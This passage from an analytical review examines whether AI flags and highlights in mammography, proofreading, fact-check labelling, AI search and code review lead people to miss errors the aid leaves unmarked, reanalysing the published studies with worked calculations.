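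### Sorting cases and replacing readers

Other recent studies give AI a larger role and provide even less information about unmarked regions. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in which no radiologist read the examinations that the AI classed as low risk. Radiologists read about a third of all examinations. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women called back rose by nearly as much.

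With this arrangement, a cancer in a low-risk examination goes undetected at that screening however careful the radiologists are. The hospital requires them to rely on the AI for these examinations, so the number of such cancers depends only on how many the AI misses. The increase in detection doesn't show how radiologists search the remaining third of examinations.

AI can also replace one of the two readers. Dembrower and colleagues tested this in Stockholm, and AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives overall. The AI and the radiologist read independently in this design. If the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's findings, the AI's marks cannot distract from the rest of the image, but knowing that a second reader will follow could still make the radiologist less careful.

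The same difficulty affected a randomised trial of the older aids. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with an aid could be an alternative to two readers without one. A second reader may catch cancers that the aid leaves unmarked, so removing that reader changes detection in unmarked regions even if the first reader searches them as carefully as before.

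### How a better total can hide a loss

The totals from MASAI can illustrate how much an outcome study may leave out. The bottom row of this table gives the real numbers of interval cancers, and the rows above it are invented breakdowns of those numbers.

| Interval cancers | Control group | AI group, no harm in unmarked regions | AI group, harm in unmarked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI, or would have been | 60 | 49 | 38 |
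| Unmarked | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| Total | 93 | 82 | 82 |

In the last column, radiologists in the AI group miss a third more of the unmarked cancers than the control group does, but total misses fall by 11. As in the break-even calculation, the gain on marked cancers outweighs the loss on unmarked ones. Both versions of the AI group fit the published result equally well.

Many interval cancers aren't reading errors, because some tumours appear or become visible only after the screening. This makes the count even less sensitive to changes in reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, only about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were clearly visible at screening. A change in how often radiologists missed visible but unmarked tumours might involve only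 a handful of women.

To study cancers missed where the aid showed no mark, researchers would need the original mammogram of every woman later diagnosed with cancer, the marks as the radiologist saw them, and the radiologist's decisions before and after the marks appeared. Reviewers who did not know which group a woman was in could then judge whether the cancer was visible and whether a mark covered it.

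They would need the same information for the control group. Lång and colleagues state that the AI never analysed the control group's examinations. If the images still exist, running the same version of the software on them would show which cancers it would have marked. The most useful comparison would be among examinations with a score of 10, because two radiologists read these in both groups. Leaving out the top 1% would also remove the effect of the instruction to call those women back.

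Even a trial as large as MASAI may be too small to show whether radiologists using AI miss more of the visible cancers it leaves unmarked. Suppose each group included 55 such cancers, and radiologists working without AI found 40% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% with AI, a trial would need about 350 such cancers per group, or roughly 340,000 women in each. Pooling several screening programmes could supply that many if they all stored the marks.

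### Colonoscopy

Colonoscopy could provide a more direct test. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera while software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video. A radiologist can look again at any part of a mammogram, but an unmarked polyp may be on the doctor's screen for only a few seconds and not reappear.

The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. Suppose a patient has two adenomas and the software draws a box around only one. If the doctor removes that one and overlooks the other, the patient still counts toward the detection rate. The rate can therefore rise with the software even if doctors miss more of the polyps it leaves unmarked.

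In a tandem examination, the patient has two colonoscopies in a row, so researchers can count the polyps that the doctor missed the first time. Video of the first examination would show whether each missed polyp was in view and whether the software boxed it. An eye tracker would show whether the doctor looked at it. To compare this with examinations without an aid, researchers could run the software on other patients' videos with its boxes hidden from the doctor, then count how many of the unboxed polyps the doctor found.

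## Experiments with flagged prose

In a proofreading experiment, the researchers insert the errors and know which ones the software will mark. They can therefore count the unmarked errors that participants miss, which the screening trials did not do, and compare that count with the number missed by people who edited the same text with no marks.

### A business letter in Word

In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five correct passages that it also underlined, and five errors that it left unmarked. One of the unmarked errors was "role-out", which should have been "roll-out". The researchers split the students into stronger and weaker writers by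 their verbal scores on admission tests, and counted the remaining mistakes of each kind.

With the checker on, both groups corrected more of the underlined errors, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. Both groups also spoiled correct text by following false flags, and the stronger writers were no less likely to do this. On the unmarked errors, the stronger writers did best when they worked without the checker. With it on, they left about twice as many of these errors and did no better than the weaker writers. The weaker writers also did worse with the checker on, but the loss was smaller. Galletta and colleagues had expected the weaker writers to have the larger loss, because they thought these writers would put more faith in unmarked text.

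Everyone edited the same letter, so the unmarked errors were equally hard with and without the checker. The experiment is therefore the most direct evidence that flags can increase misses in unmarked prose, but it was small. The four groups averaged 16 people, and each person had only five unmarked errors to find. The stronger writers' misses could have doubled only if they averaged 2.5 or fewer without the checker, so the extra misses were at most 2.5 per person. A different letter with different errors could have given a noticeably different figure.

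CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* reports more dramatic results for 33 undergraduates. Stronger writers left an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weaker writers left 12.3 and 17. These totals combine all kinds of mistakes, and two of them exceed the 15 test items in the letter described above. The students may have edited a different version, or the count may have included mistakes they introduced. Following one false flag can lead to others. If a writer accepts Word's advice to change "regression" to "regressions" in "Multiple regression was run", the checker then underlines "was". The rise from 5 to 16 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many unmarked errors the students overlooked.

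The students had some reason to try hard. According to CBS News, the researchers promised them credit based on their performance, although everyone eventually received the same amount.

### Trust from outside the experiment

Word flagged only half of the real errors in the letter, and half of its flags were false. Someone who knew this would have had little reason to rely on it. But the students edited a single letter, and nobody told them how accurate the checker was. They could have learned this by noticing that its flags were often wrong, as the participants in Wiczorek and colleagues' study apparently did, but they accepted many of the false flags, so they probably did not recognize them as false.

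Their trust more likely came from years of using Word, which underlines nearly every ordinary typing error. It is less reliable with other kinds of error. Galletta and colleagues cite an analysis in which Word 2003 caught only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors. Many of the unmarked errors in the Pittsburgh study were real words in the wrong place. CBS News lists "rolls" for "roles", "please fined attached" and "Web sight".

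The Bayesian reader from earlier sections shows how much misplaced trust would double the misses. With a *d*′ of 2, it misses 16% of errors when working alone. If it knew that the checker caught half of all errors, it would miss about 25% of the unmarked ones, or 1.6 times its rate alone. If it believed that the checker caught about two-thirds, as a person who relies on Word every day easily could, it would miss twice as many as it does alone. By this calculation, students who moderately overrated the checker could have doubled their misses without trying any less hard, although the result depends on how good they were at spotting errors to begin with.

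### Two settings of a simulated spell-checker

Gadala and colleagues controlled the aid's mistakes more closely. Their 47 participants each edited four passages of about 650 words, two easy and two difficult, with a simulated checker that highlighted suspect words in red and offered no corrections. Each person used a sensitive setting for one passage of each difficulty and a stricter setting for the other. The researchers presented the settings as two different tools and warned participants that the checker could make both kinds of mistake.

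On the easy passages, each setting made nine mistakes, but only the stricter one missed any misspellings. On the difficult passages, which contained 17 misspellings, each setting made 12 mistakes. The sensitive setting caught every misspelling but falsely marked 12 words, while the stricter one missed 7 misspellings and falsely marked 5 words.

Participants left similar numbers of errors with the two settings, averaging 6.8 and 7.5 on the easy passages and 11.6 and 12.0 on the difficult ones. These counts include correct words that participants made wrong. The effect of the setting depended on the editor's skill and the difficulty of the passage. On the easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting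 hardly affected the stronger editors.

The 30% difference may arise because good editors can dismiss most false flags, so extra flags do them little harm and draw their attention to errors they might have overlooked. Weaker editors are more likely to follow the false ones. But the evidence for this pattern on the easy passages is mixed. Gadala and colleagues measured ability in two ways, by the errors people left in the four passages and by a separate dictation test. The effect of the setting depended on ability as measured by editing (*p* = .04), but the result for dictation was not statistically significant (*p* = .10). Neither result was significant when the researchers counted detected errors instead of correct results. The evidence that the better setting depends on ability and difficulty together is somewhat stronger, because three of the four tests were significant.

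The experiment does not show whether a checker makes people miss more unmarked errors, because nobody edited a passage without a checker. The main analysis also combined misses of marked errors, misses of unmarked errors and changes to correct words. Stronger editors may have done better with the sensitive setting because it marked six more misspellings, even if they read the unmarked words just as carefully with both settings.

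The participants' preferences are more informative about unmarked errors. The 35 people who stated a preference were not significantly more likely to choose the tool that had helped them more. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the difference between the tools was large. An editor can notice and resent a false flag, but is unaware of an error that both the editor and the checker miss. People may therefore be poor judges of an aid that misses many errors, even after using it. These participants chose without knowing their scores, and feedback might have improved their choices.

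### Laziness or hesitation

Galletta and colleagues thought the stronger writers had relied too much on the checker and behaved as if they were lazy. Galletta told CBS News that this was "a behavior problem" and not a fault in the software. Gadala and colleagues prefer the explanation already described for skilled mammogram readers. They suggest that a good speller hesitates over a word but leaves it alone because it has no mark.

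The two accounts predict that writers will miss different errors. A writer who skims should miss obvious errors as well as subtle ones, and should finish sooner. A writer who hesitates should miss only the errors they were unsure about, after spending extra time on them. Neither experiment reported where people looked or which words they were unsure about.

The examples in the news report are some evidence against hesitation as the explanation. A strong writer who notices "please fined attached" doesn't need software to know it is wrong. Errors like this are easy to recognize once noticed but easy to read past, because the wrong word sounds like the right one. If the checker made strong writers miss them, it probably did so by making them read less closely, although "role-out" could make a careful writer hesitate.

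People might read less closely out of laziness, but the wavy lines could also have drawn attention away from nearby words, and ten flags in a one-page letter would take time to deal with. Both explanations, less careful reading and hesitation, also have to allow for the weaker writers having less to lose, since they already missed many of these errors without the checker. Scoring each unmarked error separately would help distinguish the two. It would favour less careful reading if the errors strong writers stopped catching were mainly ones that most people recognise at once when shown them, and hesitation if they were mainly ones that people disagree about.

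### Headlines without a warning

Editing experiments count missed errors but do not measure what readers think an unmarked passage means. Research on fake news has measured this. In 2016 Facebook began adding the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false stories. Fact-checkers could not review every story, so a headline without the label might have been approved or never reviewed.

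Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked whether warnings on some headlines make people believe the others more. They began with a Bayesian model of a reader who has a prior belief about a headline and estimates how likely checkers are to have examined it and how often they are wrong. The reader doesn't know the aid's hit rate but can approximate it from these estimates. If the reader thinks that checkers examine a share *k* of headlines and never make mistakes, the absence of a warning multiplies the odds that a headline is false by 1 − *k*. A reader who thinks that checkers examine even a few headlines should therefore believe a headline without a warning slightly more.

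In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a "Disputed" label on six of the false headlines. In the group without warnings, false headlines averaged 0.220 and true ones 0.530. In the warning group, labeled false headlines averaged 0.187, unlabeled false headlines 0.229, and true headlines 0.542. The researchers call the higher ratings for unlabeled headlines the implied truth effect. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.01 on this scale.

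It also looks much smaller than the labels justified, although these ratings are not probabilities. Two-thirds of the unlabelled headlines in the warning group were true, compared with half of all headlines. A reader who knew how the experimenters had assigned the labels and gave a headline a 22% chance of being true should have raised that to about 36% on seeing no label. The participants did not know how the labels had been assigned, and their written comments suggested that many had not noticed or understood them.

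The second study used a conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table gives the proportion of headlines that people would consider sharing.

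| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | (29.8%) | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | (40.9%) | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp in use, people became about 6 points more willing to share false headlines with no stamp. The effect on unstamped headlines was about as large as the effect of a "TRUE" stamp, with no significant difference between the two. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, as the model predicts. With both stamps in use, a headline without one must be unchecked, so the missing stamp is no longer a reason to believe it.

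Participants also said what they thought an unstamped headline meant. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that someone had checked it and found it true, compared with 16.0% in the group with both stamps. In the first study, 21.5% of people who had seen the less noticeable label gave that answer. These answers are the clearest evidence that some readers make the inference this report calls implied verification.

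Before they started, participants learned that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked and that, if only "FALSE" stamps were used, both verified and unchecked headlines would appear without a stamp. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 12 had passed a check, 4 were true but unchecked, and 4 were false. "Checked and verified" was therefore the right answer for most unstamped headlines, so the 38.3% doesn't mean that more than a third of people misunderstood. The correct general answer was "some of each", which the questionnaire did not list, although 6.3% of people wrote it in. Trusting unstamped headlines more was reasonable on average, and it misled people only about the four false ones.

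People who saw both stamps were less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps, although the model predicts no difference. They may have judged unstamped headlines partly by comparison, finding them more credible beside headlines stamped "FALSE" and less credible beside those stamped "TRUE". This could produce much of the pattern even if nobody formed a belief about which headlines had been checked. Concern for reputation may also have mattered in the second study, because people were deciding what to share with their friends.

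### How far the headline results extend

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the implied truth effect as persisting after the labelling policy is explained. This matches the second study, in which participants had read the rules. However, Clayton and colleagues (2019) tested similar tags and reported that they did not change belief in untagged headlines. An effect as small as the one in the first study would be easy to miss in a smaller sample.

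A small effect could still matter because so many false headlines carry no warning. In the second study, a "FALSE" stamp cut willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of a stamp raised it by 6.4 points. By the earlier break-even calculation, warnings would reduce the sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them. The first study's figures for perceived accuracy give a threshold of about 21%. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at roughly a third, but note that the effect of a missing warning may be weaker where people believe most headlines are unchecked. If so, warnings that covered few headlines would do less harm than the calculation suggests.

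Some headlines lack a warning only because they are new. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Other headlines mislead readers about real events but never qualify for a warning. Document checkers similarly leave errors unflagged when they skip some passages or look for only one kind of error.

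Participants in headline experiments have to judge every item, so they cannot miss one by stopping early or looking only at flagged headlines. This isolates the effect of belief. Proofreaders decide how closely to read each sentence, and if the absence of flags leads them to read faster, they may miss more errors than the headline results suggest. They may also miss fewer, because a fact-checker's warning prompts readers to consider whether someone has verified the rest, while a wavy line may not. The headline studies show that unmarked text can gain credibility, but they give no estimate of how many more errors a proofreader would miss.

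### Posts without an AI label

An "AI-Generated" label on a picture shows only how the picture was made, not whether the post's claim is true, and a post with a real photograph can make a false claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether readers judge a claim's truth separately from the image's origin. Their 1,354 participants from the United States and the European Union each judged 24 social media posts. Half had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim.

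A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw a label on every AI-generated image. In a third group, the labels were wrong on a third of the posts, so some AI-generated images had no label and some human-made images had one. The main analysis compared the control group with the other two combined.

With labels in use, participants judging claims beside AI-generated images were better at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones. They were also worse at rejecting false claims beside human-made images, most of which had no label (*z* = −3.15, *p* = .002). Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a *d*′ of 0.47 to 0.41 (*p* = .046). They appear to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

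The researchers scored false claims beside human-made images separately and compared them with the same posts in the control group, so the result is evidence that labelling some images makes people worse at judging false claims beside unlabelled ones. The combined analysis may understate this effect because a third of the human-made images in the third group were labelled by mistake. A label tends to make people doubt the claim, which would improve their answers on false posts.

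But participants did not become more likely to believe true claims beside human-made images. If a missing label simply made posts more credible, belief in these claims should have risen too, as it did for true headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments. The instructions may also have encouraged people to use the labels as clues, since participants had to identify posts with false claims and the labelled groups were told that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

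The result suggests that readers may trust unlabelled posts on a question the labelling system never examined. An editor could make the same mistake by assuming that a paragraph without wavy lines is factually sound when the software checked only its spelling and grammar. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not test this with documents. They also did not ask whether people thought someone had verified the unlabelled posts, so people may have just been comparing them with labelled posts that looked suspicious.

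### Highlighted answers from an AI search tool

The usual proposal for AI-written text is to highlight the words or figures the model is least confident about. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Participants had to find which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length, and they could ask a search tool built on a language model.

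In an initial experiment without highlighting, people did little to check such answers. On four routine comparisons, users of the AI tool did about as well as users of an ordinary search engine. In the fifth, the model often got one car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. Only 47% of the AI tool's users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. The wrong figure was implausibly small for a large vehicle, yet nobody who received it asked about that measurement again.

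The second experiment added highlighting. The researchers assigned 120 people to see answers in plain text, with low-confidence measurements in red, or with low-confidence measurements in red and high-confidence ones in green. A measurement appeared in red if the model had given its key digits a probability of 50% or less. The first two comparisons were routine. In the third, the tool's first answer was likely to contain an error, and the error was likely to be red.

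On that comparison, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlights alone and 58% of those with red and green. The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began the third comparison by asking the whole question at once, 15 of 31 people with highlights followed up in a useful way, compared with 2 of 19 without them. Asking again helped unusually often here because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in that comparison. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake when asked again.

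Spatharioti and colleagues designed their experiment so that errors would be highlighted, and they did not score unhighlighted errors separately. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of flagging an error but not the harm of leaving one unmarked. A figure that the model got wrong with high confidence would be green in one group and unmarked in another. Patterson and Kunar's results with "Cancer Absent" messages suggest that people would be more likely to accept the green figure, but Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment included too few such errors to show whether green highlights carry this risk.

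The results put a rough limit on the possible harm. If people shown an unhighlighted error would also choose correctly 26% of the time without an aid, highlighting could lower that figure by 26 points at most. The benefit on highlighted errors was 27 to 32 points. Even if nobody chose correctly when an error was unhighlighted, highlighting would increase correct choices overall as long as it marked more than about 45 to 49% of the errors. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally hard to spot. Also, the 26% counts everyone who chose the right car, and some of them may have received a correct answer to begin with.

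This limit is low because people were already checking so little. A professional fact-checker who normally catches 80% of a model's errors could miss many more by trusting unhighlighted text, while a shopper who catches few errors could miss only a few more. This may also be why Galletta's stronger writers lost more than the weaker ones. An experiment on AI-written prose would therefore need both careful and casual readers, and confident errors that the aid leaves unmarked. It would also need a group that checks the same errors without highlighting. Asking everyone afterwards what they thought unmarked text meant would show whether those who believed the software had verified it missed the most errors.

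## Experiments with flagged code

The highlights that mark doubtful figures in an AI's answer can also mark doubtful code, but a program is harder to mark than a mammogram. A tumour occupies a particular place in the image, so there is always a right spot for the box, even if the aid fails to draw it. Some programming errors are just as easy to locate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), which tries to predict which parts of AI-written code need changing, gives an example in which the only faulty token is a comparison sign, ">=". (A token is a word, symbol or fragment that a language model handles as one unit.)

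Other errors are mismatches between two parts of the code. A comment may describe one behaviour while the function below it does something else, and each looks fine when read alone. An error can also be an omission, such as a missing check for an empty list, so the aid has no token to flag. The aid could mark the line where the check belongs, but a programmer who inspects that line will find nothing wrong.

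Unlike radiologists, programmers can also check for errors by running the code. Unit tests feed a program known inputs and compare its output with the right answers, so a failed test can expose an error that no highlight marked. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. *HiLDe* (2025) reports that in an experiment with a coding assistant, participants' programs passed all the supplied tests in 70 of 72 cases, although many still had security flaws. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of developers who repaired security flaws with a language model's help, therefore checked whether each repair stopped an actual attack as well as whether it passed the tests.

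A clean test run may also reassure people, much as an explicit all-clear seemed to in the mammogram experiments. If a programmer deals with the highlights, passes the tests and then stops checking, it is hard to tell whether they stopped because of the highlights or the tests.

### Thirty programmers and three faulty programs

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights on code generated in June 2022 by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Thirty employees of a technology company each corrected three short Python programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run unit tests at any time. Each person saw one program without highlights and the other two with different kinds of highlight.

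One kind of flag marked tokens to which Codex had assigned a probability below 0.694. A correct token can also have a low probability. For example, many names would suit a new variable, so the model may assign a low probability to whichever one it generates.

The other kind of highlight marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had nine other people correct the same programs, six people per program, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. These highlights were therefore based on unusually good information about where the errors were, whereas a commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

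| | No highlights | Low-probability highlights | Predicted-edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| All original tokens left unedited | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Highlighted tokens left unedited | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
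| Unhighlighted tokens left unedited | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

People worked significantly faster with predicted-edit highlights than with low-probability ones. People with predicted-edit highlights were also faster than those with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant (*p* = .066). The differences in tests passed were not significant either. The ten-minute limit makes both results harder to interpret, because most people without predicted-edit highlights did not finish.

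Highlighting low-probability tokens barely changed which tokens people edited. People left 73.9% of these tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 76.8% when they were not. One participant ignored these highlights as "noise" because there were so many. Highlighting predicted-edit tokens did prompt extra edits. People left 35.3% of those tokens unchanged with highlights, compared with 53.5% without.

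Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that if programmers never notice a certain kind of mistake, they never edit it, and an aid that learns from their edits never learns to flag it. The errors it leaves unflagged will tend to be ones that people also miss. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) evaluates a newer tool, Spotlight, which picks out the regions of an AI-written change that most need human review. It scores the tool against human reviewers' comments, so an error that every reviewer overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

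### Did programmers neglect the unhighlighted code?

The bottom row of the table shows that programmers with predicted-edit highlights left 87.1% of unhighlighted tokens unedited, compared with 79.3% of tokens when nothing was highlighted (*p* < .001). This difference might seem to be evidence of attention narrowing, with programmers inspecting unmarked code less closely.

But the two percentages describe different sets of tokens. The 79.3% includes the tokens that the aid would have highlighted, and the 87.1% excludes them. People edit those tokens more often than others even without highlights, so excluding them raises the percentage whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. As with cancers on a mammogram, the fair comparison is between the same unflagged items with and without the aid.

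Vasconcelos and colleagues made that comparison for the highlighted tokens but not for the others. Their averages allow a rough calculation of the missing figure. If *s* is the share of tokens with a predicted-edit highlight, then

35.3*s* + 87.1(1 − *s*) = 75.3

which gives *s* ≈ 0.23. Without highlights, people left 53.5% of those tokens unedited and 79.3% of all tokens. The rest of the tokens must therefore have survived at a rate of about

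(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5)/0.77 ≈ 87%

| | Predicted-edit tokens left unedited | Other tokens left unedited | All tokens left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 53.5% | about 87% | 79.3% |
| With predicted-edit highlights | 35.3% | 87.1% | 75.3% |

People therefore edited unhighlighted tokens about equally often in both conditions, so the averages show no narrowing. The calculation is approximate because random assignment gave the conditions slightly different mixes of programs. 11 people corrected the Base 7 program without highlights, for instance, and 9 did so with predicted-edit highlights. The distortion is probably small, because 11 people in each condition had the program that contained most of the highlights. A highlighted share of 20% to 26% in the condition without highlights would put the missing figure between 86% and 88%.

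An equal editing rate doesn't mean people found equally many unhighlighted errors. The highlights covered most of the known mistakes, so most of the other tokens were correct and a careful programmer would have left them alone. A few missed errors would hardly change the average. The measure also doesn't count omissions, because a programmer may insert a missing check without changing any of the original tokens.

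The number of characters added does not clearly fill that gap. People with predicted-edit highlights added 92 on average, and those without added 149. The people with highlights may have written fewer of the missing pieces, but they may also have made small repairs where others rewrote whole passages, and they passed at least as many tests.

### The missing case in Base 7

One of the three programs was supposed to convert a whole number to base 7. Codex's version put an extra "0" at the end of every result. The predicted-edit aid highlighted that one character, and deleting it made the program pass every unit test. The program still gave a wrong answer in one special case because Codex had left out the code to handle it, and no highlight marked the omission.

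Three of the nine people with predicted-edit highlights submitted the program with this error, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that highlighting caused the mistake. Even if predicted-edit highlights had no effect, at least three of the five mistakes in the predicted-edit and no-highlight groups would fall in the predicted-edit group about 40% of the time.

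People could make this mistake only if they passed the tests, and more people passed them with predicted-edit highlights. If the overall finishing rates applied to this program, about five of the nine people with those highlights would have finished, compared with about three of the eleven without highlights. About two-thirds of the finishers in each group would then have submitted the incomplete program.

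Those who made the mistake with predicted-edit highlights took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes with no highlights and 9.1 with low-probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the faster submissions may reflect overreliance on the highlights, but they call the analysis exploratory and inconclusive. They also note that programmers may be likely to make this error with or without highlights. The faster times could instead mean that the highlight led people straight to the extra "0", and that they thought they were done once the tests passed.

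The interviews offer more direct evidence of implied verification than the editing data do. Several participants said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." That is a reasonable reading of the AI's confidence, but the AI can be confident in code that has not been checked. Other participants recognised that highlights could not mark missing code. The researchers did not report whether people who trusted unhighlighted code missed more errors in it.

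HiLDe is a coding assistant that highlights uncertain tokens and offers alternatives to each, with explanations. Eighteen participants used it for two tasks and an ordinary assistant based on the same model for two others, and 70 of the 72 programs passed. Participants left an average of 2.7 security flaws with HiLDe and 3.9 with the ordinary assistant. They considered each suggestion for about 76 seconds before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

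*HiLDe* does not separate flaws in highlighted code from flaws elsewhere, but one of its examples resembles the Base 7 case. A program had to confirm that a file was inside a permitted folder. HiLDe users often chose an alternative that blocked paths leading out through a parent folder, but none of them blocked symbolic links, which are files that redirect the program to another location. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed the whole problem after reading outside documentation. Choosing a suggested improvement may have made HiLDe users think the job was finished, but a single success with the ordinary assistant is very little evidence of that.

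### Starting from an AI's review

In ordinary code review, one programmer comments on another's work before the team accepts it. Unlike highlights, these comments explain what is wrong as well as where. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how reviews change when the reviewer starts from comments written by AI. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and comments that contradicted the code. Twenty-nine experienced developers completed 72 reviews.

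Participants began a third of the reviews with no help and another third with a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers gave them a review that named every planted problem and nothing else, and told them that an AI had produced it.

The GPT-4 reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average. When developers started from these reviews, their final reviews included a median of 50%, the same as for developers who worked alone. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the developers focused on the places mentioned in GPT-4's reviews and found few other planted problems.

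This could be a large drop in detection in unflagged code or almost none, depending on which problems the developers working alone found. A hypothetical breakdown of 100 planted problems illustrates this.

| | 42 problems GPT-4 named | 58 problems GPT-4 missed | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with the GPT-4 review | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Found alone, if GPT-4 named the easy problems | 40 | 10 | 50 |
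| Found alone, if both sets were equally hard | 21 | 29 | 50 |

In the second row, developers with the GPT-4 review found only two fewer of the problems it missed than developers without it. In the third row, they found 21 fewer, and detection fell from 50% to 14%. The top row assumes that developers kept every planted problem GPT-4 named. If they discarded some, they must have found more of the problems it missed to reach the same total.

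Tufano and colleagues did not sort the unaided results in this way, but they could, because everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help started from the same GPT-4 review, and the data are public. Each condition would provide roughly 56 chances to find a problem that GPT-4 had missed. That is enough to reveal a drop as large as the one from 50% to 14%, but probably not a modest one.

The equal totals are also imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, the GPT-4 review barely changed the odds of reporting a planted problem, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half to twice the odds without the review. A detection rate of 50% could therefore become anything from 33% to 66%. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small.

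The reviews that listed every planted problem allow a fairer comparison, which the paper does not make. These reviews flagged no other problems, so developers found any additional ones themselves. Their final reviews reported an average of 9.6 problems, of which four were planted and 5.6 were not. Developers working alone reported 7.7. If about two of those were planted, as a 50% detection rate implies, they found about 5.7 others.

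On this rough calculation, developers found just as many unflagged problems when they started from a complete list of the planted ones. This is evidence against a large narrowing effect, but the total number of reported problems is too uncertain to rule out a loss of two or three per review. The additional problems were also not a fixed set with known answers. Two outside developers rated those found without AI as less severe, on average, than the planted ones, and a reviewer could keep reporting minor problems while missing a serious bug.

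### Which lines reviewers discuss

Tufano and colleagues' main evidence for a change in attention is which lines developers commented on. Across all the reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews and 407 for those who started from the complete lists. Individual reviews covered similar numbers of lines in all three conditions, but reviews that started from the same AI comments overlapped more.

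Some of that overlap would occur even if attention did not narrow, because two developers who keep the same AI comments necessarily discuss the same lines, even if both search the rest of the program carefully. Counting comments also misses lines that a developer reads and finds sound. The count would be more informative if it excluded the AI's comments and showed whether developers' own comments clustered near them.

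Developers with an AI review did not finish sooner, which makes it somewhat less likely that they stopped searching early. They took 56 or 57 minutes on average, depending on the type of review, compared with 42 for developers working alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some of that time went to reading and checking the AI's comments. Developers' confidence in their reviews was about the same in all three conditions.

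An existing comment can also help people find other errors. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing earlier review comments. The comments could help reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one missing check might remind a reviewer to look for others.

Reviewers also neglect parts of the code when they have no aid. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, also described by Tufano and colleagues, 106 people were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review. A researcher who counts missed bugs in unflagged files therefore has to use the same file order with and without the aid. Otherwise, the researcher could blame the aid for a bug that was missed because it came near the end, when the reviewer was losing patience.

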